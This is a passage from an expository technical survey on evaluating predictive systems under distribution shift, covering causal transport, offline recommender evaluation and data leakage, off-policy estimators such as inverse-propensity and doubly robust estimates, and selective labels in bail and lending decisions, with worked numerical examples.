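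The split depends on the choice of $S$. Cai and colleagues' standard choice has a density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target densities. For groups A and B, this gives a shared mix of 58% and 42%, and the parts become about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09. The estimate for changed outcomes stays almost the same, but much more of the loss moves between the two parts that concern the mix of people. Cai and colleagues accept that the boundary between those two parts is somewhat arbitrary, but they found that their broad conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of $S$.

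### Which shift dominates in real data?

Machine-learning research has concentrated on covariate shift, but Liu, Wang and colleagues' *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that conditional shift was usually the larger problem. The paper applied Cai and colleagues' method to American census records and traffic data from several countries. In 169 pairs of places or periods, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The fall was due mainly to conditional shift in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its detailed results.

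They studied seven pairs more closely, using 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. In the table, $R^2$ measures how well accuracy in the source predicted accuracy in the target across these models, from 0 for no straight-line relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| Prediction and move | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
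| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by changing the age mix of Californians, because they had found so few natural examples dominated by covariate shift. The pair shows that covariate shift can also reduce accuracy. But models that did well in the source also tended to do well in the target when covariate shift dominated, whereas validation scores were a much poorer guide to choosing a model when conditional shift dominated.

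Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs cause many conditional shifts in data of this kind. The California income model lacked data on how well people spoke English, which affects earnings differently in mainly Spanish-speaking Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency substantially reduced the loss due to conditional shift and improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 algorithms. It made no significant difference in South Dakota, so which missing inputs matter depends on the destination. Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be less common for images and text, because a picture usually contains most of what someone needs to label it.

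*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the paper, reports that algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones. Local data helped more than these algorithms did. In Puerto Rico, 250 extra training examples were more useful when they came from the groups with the largest conditional shift, such as college graduates in business and education, than when they came from the whole population.

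Gardner and colleagues found that across 15 prediction tasks, including several medical ones, the fall in accuracy was strongly related to how much the outcome rate had changed. This doesn't show that prevalence shift was the cause, since covariate and conditional shifts can also change the outcome rate. Methods designed for prevalence shift did not close the gap in accuracy. Part of the relationship may come from using accuracy as the measure, since a model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate where 10% of people have the outcome and 70% accurate where 30% do.

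Neither collection of tasks is a random sample. Liu and colleagues counted only large falls in accuracy, and Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a clear gap. The evidence that conditional shift is the usual cause is therefore strongest for census and traffic data, and the 80% figure is not a safe estimate for hospitals.

### When a treatment effect carries over

A system that recommends treatments needs to know what a treatment would do to the people in front of it, so the question of transfer becomes causal. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Let $t$ be the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ an age group, with $P$ for Los Angeles and $Q$ for New York. The notation $do(t)$ means that researchers assign the treatment, as opposed to observing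 who chooses it. Their transport formula is

$$Q(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(t), z)\,Q(z)$$

To estimate a treatment's average benefit in New York from a trial in Los Angeles, researchers can average the trial's results for each age group, weighted by New York's age mix. Suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in people under 60 and by 2 points in everyone else. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 60 but only 40% of New Yorkers are, the average benefit is 7.6 points in Los Angeles and 5.2 points in New York.

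The formula assumes that people of the same age respond equally in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim express such assumptions in a selection diagram. This is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, that also has markers pointing to every variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means making the strong assumption that the process behind it is the same in both places. The diagram for the New York example has a marker on age but not on the outcome.

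Researchers can't tell from the data alone where the markers belong. Suppose they recorded language skill instead of age, and the two cities differ in skill. Skill has no effect on the outcome but is related to age, which does affect how people respond to treatment. If New Yorkers learn languages younger and the cities have the same age mix, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the result needs adjusting, even though the recorded data could look identical in both cases.

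Transport is impossible when two causal models fit the diagram and all the available data from both places but imply different effects in the target. This can happen if something about New York changes how the outcome arises, while an unrecorded factor, such as wealth, influences both who takes the treatment and who recovers. The Los Angeles trial result then doesn't carry over to New York, and researchers can't use New York's records to separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of wealth. If there were no such unrecorded factor, they could estimate the treatment's effect from New York's records alone.

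Some differences don't stop a result from carrying over. If New Yorkers differ only in being more willing to take the treatment, the effect measured in the trial still applies to them, because the trial assigned treatment at random. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that takes any selection diagram and returns a correct transport formula whenever one exists.

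The procedure depends on an accurate diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing one requires more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. Researchers have to know in advance which processes differ between the two populations. In the income example, Liu and colleagues identified English proficiency as a missing input only after they had outcomes from Puerto Rico.

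## Do a recommender's scores on past data predict its results with live users?

Mancino and colleagues cite a figure that more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on offline evaluation, which tests recommenders on past data. But that data records how people responded to an earlier system, and a new system will show them different things. The past data and the live system are therefore different settings, even if the customers and products are the same. Offline scores predicted live clicks well in an experiment at one large shop, but on another platform's data they ranked recommenders in roughly the reverse of the order based on fuller records of people's preferences.

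### What a log leaves out

People can click only on items they see. The chance that a log contains a user's click on an item is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{click in log}) = P(\text{item shown}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{item shown})$$

A shop choosing a new recommender wants to know how likely people are to click on an item once they see it, but the number of clicks in a log also depends on how often the old recommender showed the item. Suppose half of the people who see film A click on it, and the same is true of film B. The old recommender showed A to 10,000 people and B to 100, so the log contains 5,000 clicks on A and 50 on B. If researchers hide a tenth of the clicks and ask a new recommender to find them, about 500 of the hidden clicks will be on A and five on B. A recommender that favours popular films will do well on this test, while one that finds good films the old system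 rarely showed will get little credit.

Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". If the old system had shown films at random, the log would have gaps but wouldn't favour A over B. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) explains that the gaps in real logs depend on what the system displayed and how users behaved. Ratings have further gaps because people may not rate things they have no strong opinion about. Researchers can give more weight to clicks on rarely shown items, but only if they know how likely each item was to appear.

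Offline scores could mislead even if the log were complete. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* that a system that predicted behaviour perfectly would recommend what people were going to choose anyway. Its offline score would be perfect, but it might not add any sales.

### How a model can learn from the future

Many researchers divide a log by a method called leave-one-out. They hide each user's last interaction and train the model on everything else. A user's own training data all comes before their hidden interaction, but the model also learns from other users, whose histories may continue for years after it. The invented example below is similar to one in Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*. Bold type marks the hidden items.

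| User | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Films 1 and 2 | **Film 3** | | |
| Ben | Films 1 and 2 | | Films 3 and 4 | **Film 6** |
| Carl | | | Films 4 and 6 | **Film 3** |

When the model predicts Ann's choice in 2019, it can use the fact that Ben, who had watched the same two films, watched film 3 in 2020. A real system could not have had that information in 2019. This leakage can raise the model's score, but it can also lower it. Ben and Carl both watched film 4, so the model may recommend it to Ann. If film 4 came out in 2020, Ann could not have chosen it in 2019, so the recommendation counts as a miss, even though a real system would never have made it.

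A global time cut-off prevents both errors. If the cut-off is the start of 2021, the model trains on everything before that date, and the test covers Ben's film 6 and Carl's film 3. The test excludes Ann because she watched nothing in 2021. This method usually leaves fewer test users because it excludes everyone with no activity after the cut-off.

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on four recommenders, using ten years of data from each of MovieLens (a film-rating site), Yelp, Amazon music and Amazon electronics. They tested users whose last interaction fell in a given year. They trained the models on data up to the end of that year, then added the later years one at a time. All four models recommended items that did not yet exist at test time. With all ten years included, such items made up a fifth of one model's recommendations for Amazon electronics, but almost none on MovieLens.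 Adding later data changed accuracy by between −38% and +90%, and also changed the models' ranking.

Leakage may not explain all of this, since each added year also gave the models more training examples. The 90% gain came from Amazon music, where the training set grew sixfold.

Hidasi and Czapp provide more direct evidence that leave-one-out can be an easier test. They measured the share of steps from one item to the next in the test data that had already appeared in the training data. In one online shop's log, the share was 36% with leave-one-out and 24% with a time cut-off. In a log covering only 18 days, the two methods hardly differed, presumably because behaviour had little time to change.

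### What later studies of splitting found

Researchers have been slow to abandon leave-one-out. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of the 75 papers it checked from 2022 to 2024 used it. The papers were on sequential recommenders, which use the order of a person's past actions to predict the next one.

In *SplitLight*, Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026) applied leave-one-out to Diginetica, a log of clicks at an online shop, and found leakage in 89% of the test targets. They also trained SASRec, a popular sequential model, on six datasets and compared its NDCG@10 under leave-one-out and a time cut-off.

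| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Time cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| MovieLens-20M (films) | 0.160 | 0.084 |
| Zvuk (music streaming) | 0.259 | 0.153 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Diginetica (online shop) | 0.166 | 0.144 |
| Dressipi (fashion) | 0.132 | 0.134 |

The score roughly halved on both MovieLens datasets but fell by only 13% on Diginetica, even though leakage affected 89% of Diginetica's test targets. The share of affected targets is evidently not enough to tell how inflated a score is. The two methods also test different users, so leakage isn't the only difference between the two columns. In MovieLens-20M, 83% of the users in the test period after the cut-off did not appear in the training data.

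Leave-one-out testing also barely tests how a recommender handles new products, because almost every item appears in the training data. With a time cut-off on the Dressipi fashion data, a third of the test items were new. Researchers often remove such items, but when Volodkevich and colleagues kept them, SASRec's score fell from 0.134 to 0.097. The lower score is closer to what a fashion shop with changing stock should expect.

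After choosing a time cut-off, researchers must still decide which of a user's later actions the model should predict. Gusak and colleagues consider the test closest to real use to be one where the model predicts each action in turn from everything before it. They trained three neural recommenders on eight datasets, with more than 100 settings each, and checked how well simpler tests reproduced this test's ranking. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ for NDCG@10. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs in the same order, so a $\tau$ of 0.71 means they agree on about 86% of pairs.

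| What the model had to predict | Agreement with the most realistic test ($\tau$) |
|---|---|
| A random action after the cut-off | 0.91 |
| The last action after the cut-off | 0.83 |
| Each user's last action, with no cut-off (leave-one-out) | 0.71 |
| The first action after the cut-off | 0.62 |
| All actions after the cut-off, as one set | 0.43 |

Two of the tests with a time cut-off agreed less well than leave-one-out. The first action after the cut-off is a poor test target because the cut-off often falls between visits. On Zvuk, the median gap before that action was four days, compared with 14 seconds between actions overall.

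Leave-one-out did better when Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each algorithm, ranking them in nearly the same order as the realistic evaluation. It therefore seems more reliable for choosing between a few well-tuned algorithms than for choosing among many settings, at least for the four algorithms they compared.

### Ranking against a small sample

Another common shortcut is to rank the hidden item against perhaps 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. This saves computing time but makes weak recommenders look strong. Suppose a model ranks the hidden item 1,490th out of 10,000. About 15% of the catalogue ranks above it, so a random sample of 100 will contain about 15 better-ranked items. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that the hidden item will make the top 20 more than 90% of the time.

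Ranking only a sample of items can also change which model scores higher. On one shopping dataset, model A's recall@20 was 8.1% higher than model B's when both ranked every item, but 4.7% lower when both ranked only 100 sampled items.

Some researchers have nevertheless proposed sampling to correct for bias in the log, particularly if popular items are more likely to be sampled. If the log is biased and the sampled and full tests give different results, the sampled test might be more accurate. Researchers can find out only by comparing both results with better evidence of what people like.

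### Logs compared with fuller evidence of preferences

Parajuli and colleagues made this comparison using two datasets that each contain an ordinary log and a smaller, much more complete record.

For MovieLens, the log contains about 32 million ratings from about 200,000 users. The fuller record comes from 51 active users, who rated their interest in watching films that several algorithms recommended. The second dataset, KuaiRec, comes from the short-video app Kuaishou. Its log covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, with data for 16% of the possible user-video pairs. The fuller record covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, with data for 99.6% of pairs, because the platform deliberately showed those users nearly all of those videos. KuaiRec measures preference by the watch ratio, viewing time divided by the video's length.

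The team trained 45 models, many of them in several versions, and ranked them by NDCG on held-out parts of each log. They then trained the same models on the whole log and ranked them using the fuller record. They ran the log-based test in 27 ways, varying list length, the definition of a relevant item and whether models ranked all items or a sample of 1,000. The table gives the range of Kendall's $\tau$ across those 27 designs.

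| What the fuller record measured | Lowest $\tau$ | Highest $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: "very interested", top 10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| MovieLens: "very interested", top 100 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| MovieLens: at least "interested", top 10 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| KuaiRec: watched at least 85%, top 10 | −0.46 | −0.17 |
| KuaiRec: watched at least twice through, top 10 | −0.55 | −0.19 |

Parajuli and colleagues consider the first row the most useful in practice, since people look at short lists and want films they would really like to see. Even the best design in that row matched the viewers' judgements on only about 65% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was better for lists of 100, perhaps because it is easier to tell from logs which models include good films somewhere in a long list than which put them at the top.

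The top two models on the MovieLens judgements, both versions of BiasedSVD, ranked 40th and 38th under the log-based design that agreed best with those judgements. Neither ranked higher than 22nd under any design. But the next three models on the judgements, all versions of a method called fsSLIM, took the top three places on the log.

On KuaiRec, every correlation between the rankings on the log and on the fuller record was negative, so a developer would usually have done better to reverse the log's ranking. BiasedSVD again came first on the fuller record, with an NDCG@10 of 0.67, but scored almost zero on the log.

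Sampling popular items more often gave slightly better agreement for short MovieLens lists but much worse for long ones, and no design was best in every case.

Parajuli and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the reversal on KuaiRec but did not isolate one. Some of their models were designed for ratings and had to use watch ratios instead. The data also lacked a usable time order, so the team couldn't apply a time cut-off. Another possibility is that the two tests measure different abilities. Scoring well on the log requires predicting which videos Kuaishou had shown each user, while the fuller record mainly tests predictions of how much of a video someone will watch.

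The fuller records also have weaknesses. Fifty-one active MovieLens users are a small and unusual group, and their saying that a film looks interesting does not mean they would watch it. The researchers' selection of films for judging may also have favoured popular ones, which would make the log appear more accurate than it is. Neither record shows how people would respond to a new recommender in daily use.

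### A live experiment at an online shop

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, compared offline scores with live results at OTTO, a large German online shop. They trained one model to predict both which product a visitor would click next and whether the visitor would order it. A setting controlled how much weight each goal received, and they randomly assigned a fifth of users to each of five settings. Over two weeks in 2024, the experiment recorded about 26.5 million impressions (times a recommendation appeared on someone's screen).

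Wilm and Normann's offline measures were recall@20, calculated on clicks, and order density, the share of clicks on the model's top 20 products that led to an order. The coefficients below can be read as percentages. For example, 1% higher recall went with a click rate about 0.9% higher.

| Offline measure | Live result | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per impression | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
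| Order density | Purchases per click | 1.26 | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Purchases per click | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Higher Recall@20 therefore predicted more clicks but fewer purchases per click. Whether this helped the shop depended on its goal. For sales, the increase in clicks outweighed the drop in purchases per click, because 0.9% more clicks and 0.2% fewer purchases per click give about 0.7% more purchases per impression. Wilm and Normann also found that favouring recall over order density increased the number of units sold.

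This is good evidence that an offline score can predict live behaviour, but only within a narrow range. The offline measures took five values, all from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show that recall could be used to choose between two unrelated algorithms. The negative relationship may also be specific to this design, in which giving more weight to clicks means giving less to orders, whereas a better model might improve both.

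### Simulated users

Simulations let researchers compare very different algorithms without a live service. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. A typical environment had 1,700 items and 1,000 artificial users who preferred some item topics to others. The team tuned and scored each recommender on an initial set of ratings, then repeatedly let it recommend items, collected the users' ratings and retrained it on the growing data.

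Offline scores correlated with the average rating of the recommended items in all six environments. But once a recommender had a fairly high NDCG, raising it further made little difference to how much the users liked its recommendations.

There were also some large exceptions. In one environment, users grew fonder of topics they saw often. A recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings did far better there than random recommendations, although the two had nearly the same offline NDCG. Its recommendations had changed users' tastes, an effect that a fixed log can't reproduce. Another recommender, AutoRec, was barely better than random at first but soon matched the best recommenders after training on responses to its own recommendations.

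Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings uniformly at random, which avoided the exposure bias of a real log. Their positive result therefore shows how well offline tests can work with unusually good data, and it is consistent with the much weaker agreement that Parajuli and colleagues later found using real logs.

### Does a winning algorithm keep winning?

A company with little data of its own might adopt the algorithm that did best in published comparisons. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalizability and Predictability of Recommender Systems*, tested whether such results hold on other datasets. They ran 24 algorithms on up to 85 datasets, calculated 315 measures, and reported full results for 20 of the algorithms.

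Nearly every algorithm came first on at least one dataset by at least one measure of accuracy, but every algorithm, even the one with the best average rank (2.3), also ranked 14th or lower in at least one case. For most pairs of datasets, the settings that worked best on one were not close to the best on the other.

McElfresh and colleagues tuned most of the algorithms but ran the neural networks with default settings, which probably lowered their scores. They also held out each user's last few interactions for testing without using the same cut-off date for all users, so the training data could include interactions that happened after the ones being predicted.

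A comparison with a time cut-off also found that rankings depend on the data. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, ran 14 algorithms on 89 datasets. They treated each dataset as a round of matches in which the algorithm with the higher NDCG@10 wins. The Bradley–Terry model, also used to rank chess players, then gives each algorithm a strength $p$ such that

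$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The rankings changed most between the 20 datasets where the order of a user's actions carried the most information and the 20 where it carried the least.

| Algorithm | Rank where order matters most | Rank where order matters least |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 1 | 10 |
| GASATF | 2 | 11 |
| LightGCN | 3 | 1 |
| Seq-KNN | 4 | 3 |
| ALS | 11 | 2 |

SASRec and GASATF are designed to learn from the order of users' interactions. When Grishina and colleagues shuffled the timestamps in the sequential datasets and retrained the models, the sequential models lost their advantage, so the advantage does seem to come from order. The contrast in the table may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team counted datasets without timestamps as non-sequential and assigned them random timestamps, which left a sequential model with no real order to learn from.

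LightGCN ranked more consistently than some other winners, staying in the top three whether the datasets were dense or sparse, had long or short user histories, or were sequential or not.

Grishina and colleagues also used their ranking method to predict the best algorithm for datasets it had not seen. After learning from 79 datasets, three versions of the method picked the best of 14 algorithms for a new dataset 24% to 28% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 7% of the time, and picking the algorithm with the highest average score succeeded 2% of the time. The method's first choice was among the true top three in 64% to 78% of cases. A developer can therefore use published results to draw up a shortlist, but still has to compare the candidates on local data.

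### Offline tests as a first filter

Live experiments are too slow and expensive to replace offline tests altogether. Hidasi and Czapp note that it can take weeks or months to detect a difference in a noisy measure such as sales, and that some customers receive worse recommendations during that time. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the company owns the system and its data. A researcher with a public log can test hundreds of models without affecting users, and others can check the results.

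Hidasi and Czapp defend offline evaluation on these grounds, but they describe its relationship with live performance as loose and warn that very small differences in offline scores don't translate into differences in live performance. Krauth and colleagues similarly treat failure in a simple simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, but they don't treat success there as proof that it will work with real people.

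Offline tests are therefore better for discarding clearly poor systems than for picking the best one. A strict filter can discard the best system too. On the logs that Parajuli and colleagues used, keeping only the ten highest-ranked models would have eliminated the best model on MovieLens and all five of the best on KuaiRec, under every one of the 27 designs. Letting several different kinds of model through to a live test is safer. A company that already runs live tests can also use them to check its offline measures, as OTTO did, and then filter the next set of models by the measure that best predicted the outcome it wants to improve.

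## How can a system be tested when past decisions chose which outcomes were recorded?

A shop's log has no clicks on products the old recommender never showed. A bank has no repayment record for an applicant it refused, a court can't know whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial if released, and a hospital has no result for a blood test no doctor ordered. In each case, earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could record, so developers have to test a new system on only those outcomes.

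Missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a microlending company compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment data to see which of them was right. It could not do this when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted, because there was no loan to repay. The company could therefore measure what it would gain by refusing more people, but not by lending to more.

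### Reweighting a log

Recommenders are the easier case, because a company can record how its own system chose each item. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible choice. Write $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the old system showed item $a$ to a user with characteristics $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the new system's probability. If $q(x,a)$ is the chance of a click, the new system's click rate for such users is

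$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the items that the old system showed, with each outcome multiplied by a weight. The log can supply that average. With $r_i = 1$ for a click and 0 otherwise, the inverse-propensity estimate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

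Suppose a shop has logged 1,000 displays of two items, A and B, and is considering a policy that would show A 20% of the time and B 80%.

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 80 |

The estimated click rate is 90/1,000, or 9.0%. The raw rate in the log is 55/1,000, or 5.5%, which describes the old policy.

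The weight of 8 makes the estimate unstable because each click on B moves it by 0.8 percentage points. Chance alone would typically change the number of clicks in 100 displays of B by about three, which shifts the estimate by 2.4 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 14%, so the shop can't be confident that the new policy beats the old one. Trying the new policy on 1,000 live displays would reduce the typical error to 0.9 points.

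*Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems* (Jeunen, 2019) describes the variance of such estimates as essentially unbounded when the two policies differ greatly. Researchers often cap the weights to limit this variance, but capping introduces bias. In the example, a cap of 2 would lower the estimate to 3.0%.

If the old system never showed B, weighting the recorded clicks cannot reveal how B would perform. Suppose the old system showed A all 1,000 times and got 50 clicks, while the new system would show A 20% of the time and B the rest. Each click gets a weight of 0.2, so the new system's estimated click rate is 1.0% however good B is. The true rate could be anything from 1% to 81%. Many real recommenders have this problem because they always show the same items to a given user, and Jeunen notes that the weights then lose all practical value. A company can avoid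 the problem by having its system occasionally choose items at random and recording the probabilities, although some users will get worse recommendations as a result.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Another approach is to train a model $m(x,a)$ on the log to predict clicks, then average its predictions over the items the new policy would show. This is usually less noisy, but any error in the model carries over into the answer. The doubly robust estimate starts with the model's predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them:

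$$\hat{V}_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,m(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - m(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model correctly predicts a 5% click rate for A but predicts 8% for B instead of 10%. Its predictions alone give an estimate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 8%, or 7.4%. But B received 10 clicks, two more than predicted. Those two clicks, each with a weight of 8, add 1.6 percentage points and bring the estimate to 9.0%.

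The name refers to two chances of being right, because the estimate is correct, on average and in large samples, if either the outcome model or the recorded probabilities are correct. The table shows what happens if the shop's records wrongly put B's old probability at 5%, which doubles B's weight to 16.

| | Model predicts 10% for B (right) | Model predicts 8% for B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded probability 10% (right) | 9.0% | 9.0% |
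| Recorded probability 5% (wrong) | 9.0% | 10.6% |

With the wrong probability and no model, the inverse-propensity estimate would be 16.9%.

Double robustness does little to reduce the instability in this example. With the model held fixed, one more click on B still raises the estimate by 0.8 points. The noise falls substantially only if the model can predict which users will click. If the old system never showed B, the estimate depends entirely on the model's prediction for an item it has no data on.

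### Judges who know more than the records

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem for decisions about people. The probability that a judge will release a particular defendant isn't known, so researchers have to estimate it from court records. Judges also notice things that nobody records, and these may be related to how a defendant will behave.

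Imagine 200 defendants with identical records. The judge sees that 100 of them have brought relatives to court and releases those 100, of whom 10% later miss a court date. Of the 100 the judge detains, 40% would have missed one if released. Judging by the records, each defendant appears to have had a 50% chance of release, so an inverse-propensity estimate counts every released defendant twice and puts the overall risk at 10%, when it is actually 25%. A doubly robust estimate also gives 10%, because its model learns from the same released defendants.

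Which outcomes are recorded also depends on the people the decisions are about. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that applicants use private information when deciding whether to accept a loan offer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set bail at an amount that some defendants can pay and others can't, so money also determines whose behaviour after release the court observes.

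Some defendants would not be released by any judge, for example because they are ineligible for bail. Their outcomes after release are never recorded, just as a recommender has no record of how users would respond to an item it never showed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using the experts' judgement as the missing outcome when experts consistently agree about such cases. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, the test will count that belief as correct.

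### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. In an invented example, a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and researchers have the model choose the 200 of them with the highest predicted risk to be detained as well. Of those 200, 80 had missed court.

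| | Lenient judge | Lenient judge plus model | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Released and missed court | 180 | 100 | 120 |

With the same number of releases, the model's choices lead to 100 missed court dates and the strict judge's lead to 120. Researchers know every outcome they need for this comparison because the model only detains people whom the lenient judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) reports that earlier studies used this method to show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

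The comparison can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. It also tests the model together with that judge's own 100 detentions, which may reflect things the judge noticed in court and the model would have missed.

Chen and colleagues set out the assumptions formally. Judges must differ in how readily they release similar defendants. The assignment of cases must be unrelated to unrecorded facts about the defendants, and the choice of judge may affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. Even these conditions aren't enough to calculate the risk across all defendants exactly. With two judges, the exact formula divides the difference in missed court dates by the difference in releases:

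$$\frac{0.18 - 0.12}{0.90 - 0.70} = 0.30$$

In the example, the lenient judge's 1,000 cases include 180 known failures and 100 people with unknown outcomes, so the overall risk must be between 18% and 28%. The formula's 30% is higher because it describes only the people whom the lenient judge alone would release, and they are riskier than average. The formula is right for everyone only if the unrecorded facts that make judges disagree about a defendant are unrelated to that defendant's risk. Chen and colleagues apply it within groups that share the same recorded facts, which makes this assumption more plausible, but they still consider it too strong. They recommend calculating a range instead, like the 18% to 28% here, and training models that perform well across it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gets only a range when judges know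 more than the records contain.

A sufficiently lenient judge would make the range very narrow. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes, and reports that this correction made its algorithms more accurate at predicting misconduct.

### Randomising the advice

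A court is unlikely to release defendants at random, but it can randomise whether a judge sees a model's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

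They count a decision as an error if someone on a signature bond misbehaves, or if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe errors of the cash-bail kind directly, but the overall error rate can be rewritten as

$$2\,P(\text{bond and misbehaves}) + P(\text{cash bail}) - P(\text{would misbehave on a bond})$$

The last term is unknown, but it is the same on average in both groups because the researchers chose at random which cases came with advice. It therefore cancels when they subtract one group's error rate from the other's. This works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, and if the decision about one defendant does not affect another's behaviour.

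The advice made little difference. The judge required cash bail in 25% of 943 cases without it and 26% of 948 cases with it, and the error rate did not change significantly. The tool would have required cash bail in 36% of cases.

Following the tool automatically is harder to evaluate, because the trial never tested it. In the group without advice, the tool recommended a bond for 89 people from whom the judge required cash bail. In each of those cases either the judge or the tool was wrong, but nobody knows which, so this group alone gives the difference in error rates only to within about 19 percentage points. Combining the two groups narrowed the range enough to show that the tool alone made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime. These are interim results from one county, and a tool that adds nothing for a well-informed judge there might still help elsewhere.

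Counting both kinds of error equally is also a choice. D'Amour points out that in lending, unpaid loans are visible to the company and mainly hurt it, while mistaken refusals are errors it can't see and mainly hurt creditworthy applicants. A lender that tunes its model using only observed defaults will tend to neglect those applicants.

### Missing outcomes and a new hospital

A hospital that wants to import a model may face selective labels and a different mix of patients at once. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's loss at a new hospital using patient characteristics from both hospitals and outcomes from only the tested patients at the old one. Let $D$ be 1 if a doctor at the old hospital ordered the test and 0 otherwise, $e(X)$ the chance of that for patients with inputs $X$, and $p$ and $q$ the densities of inputs at the old and new hospitals.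 Then

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)} \cdot \frac{D}{e(X)} \cdot \ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

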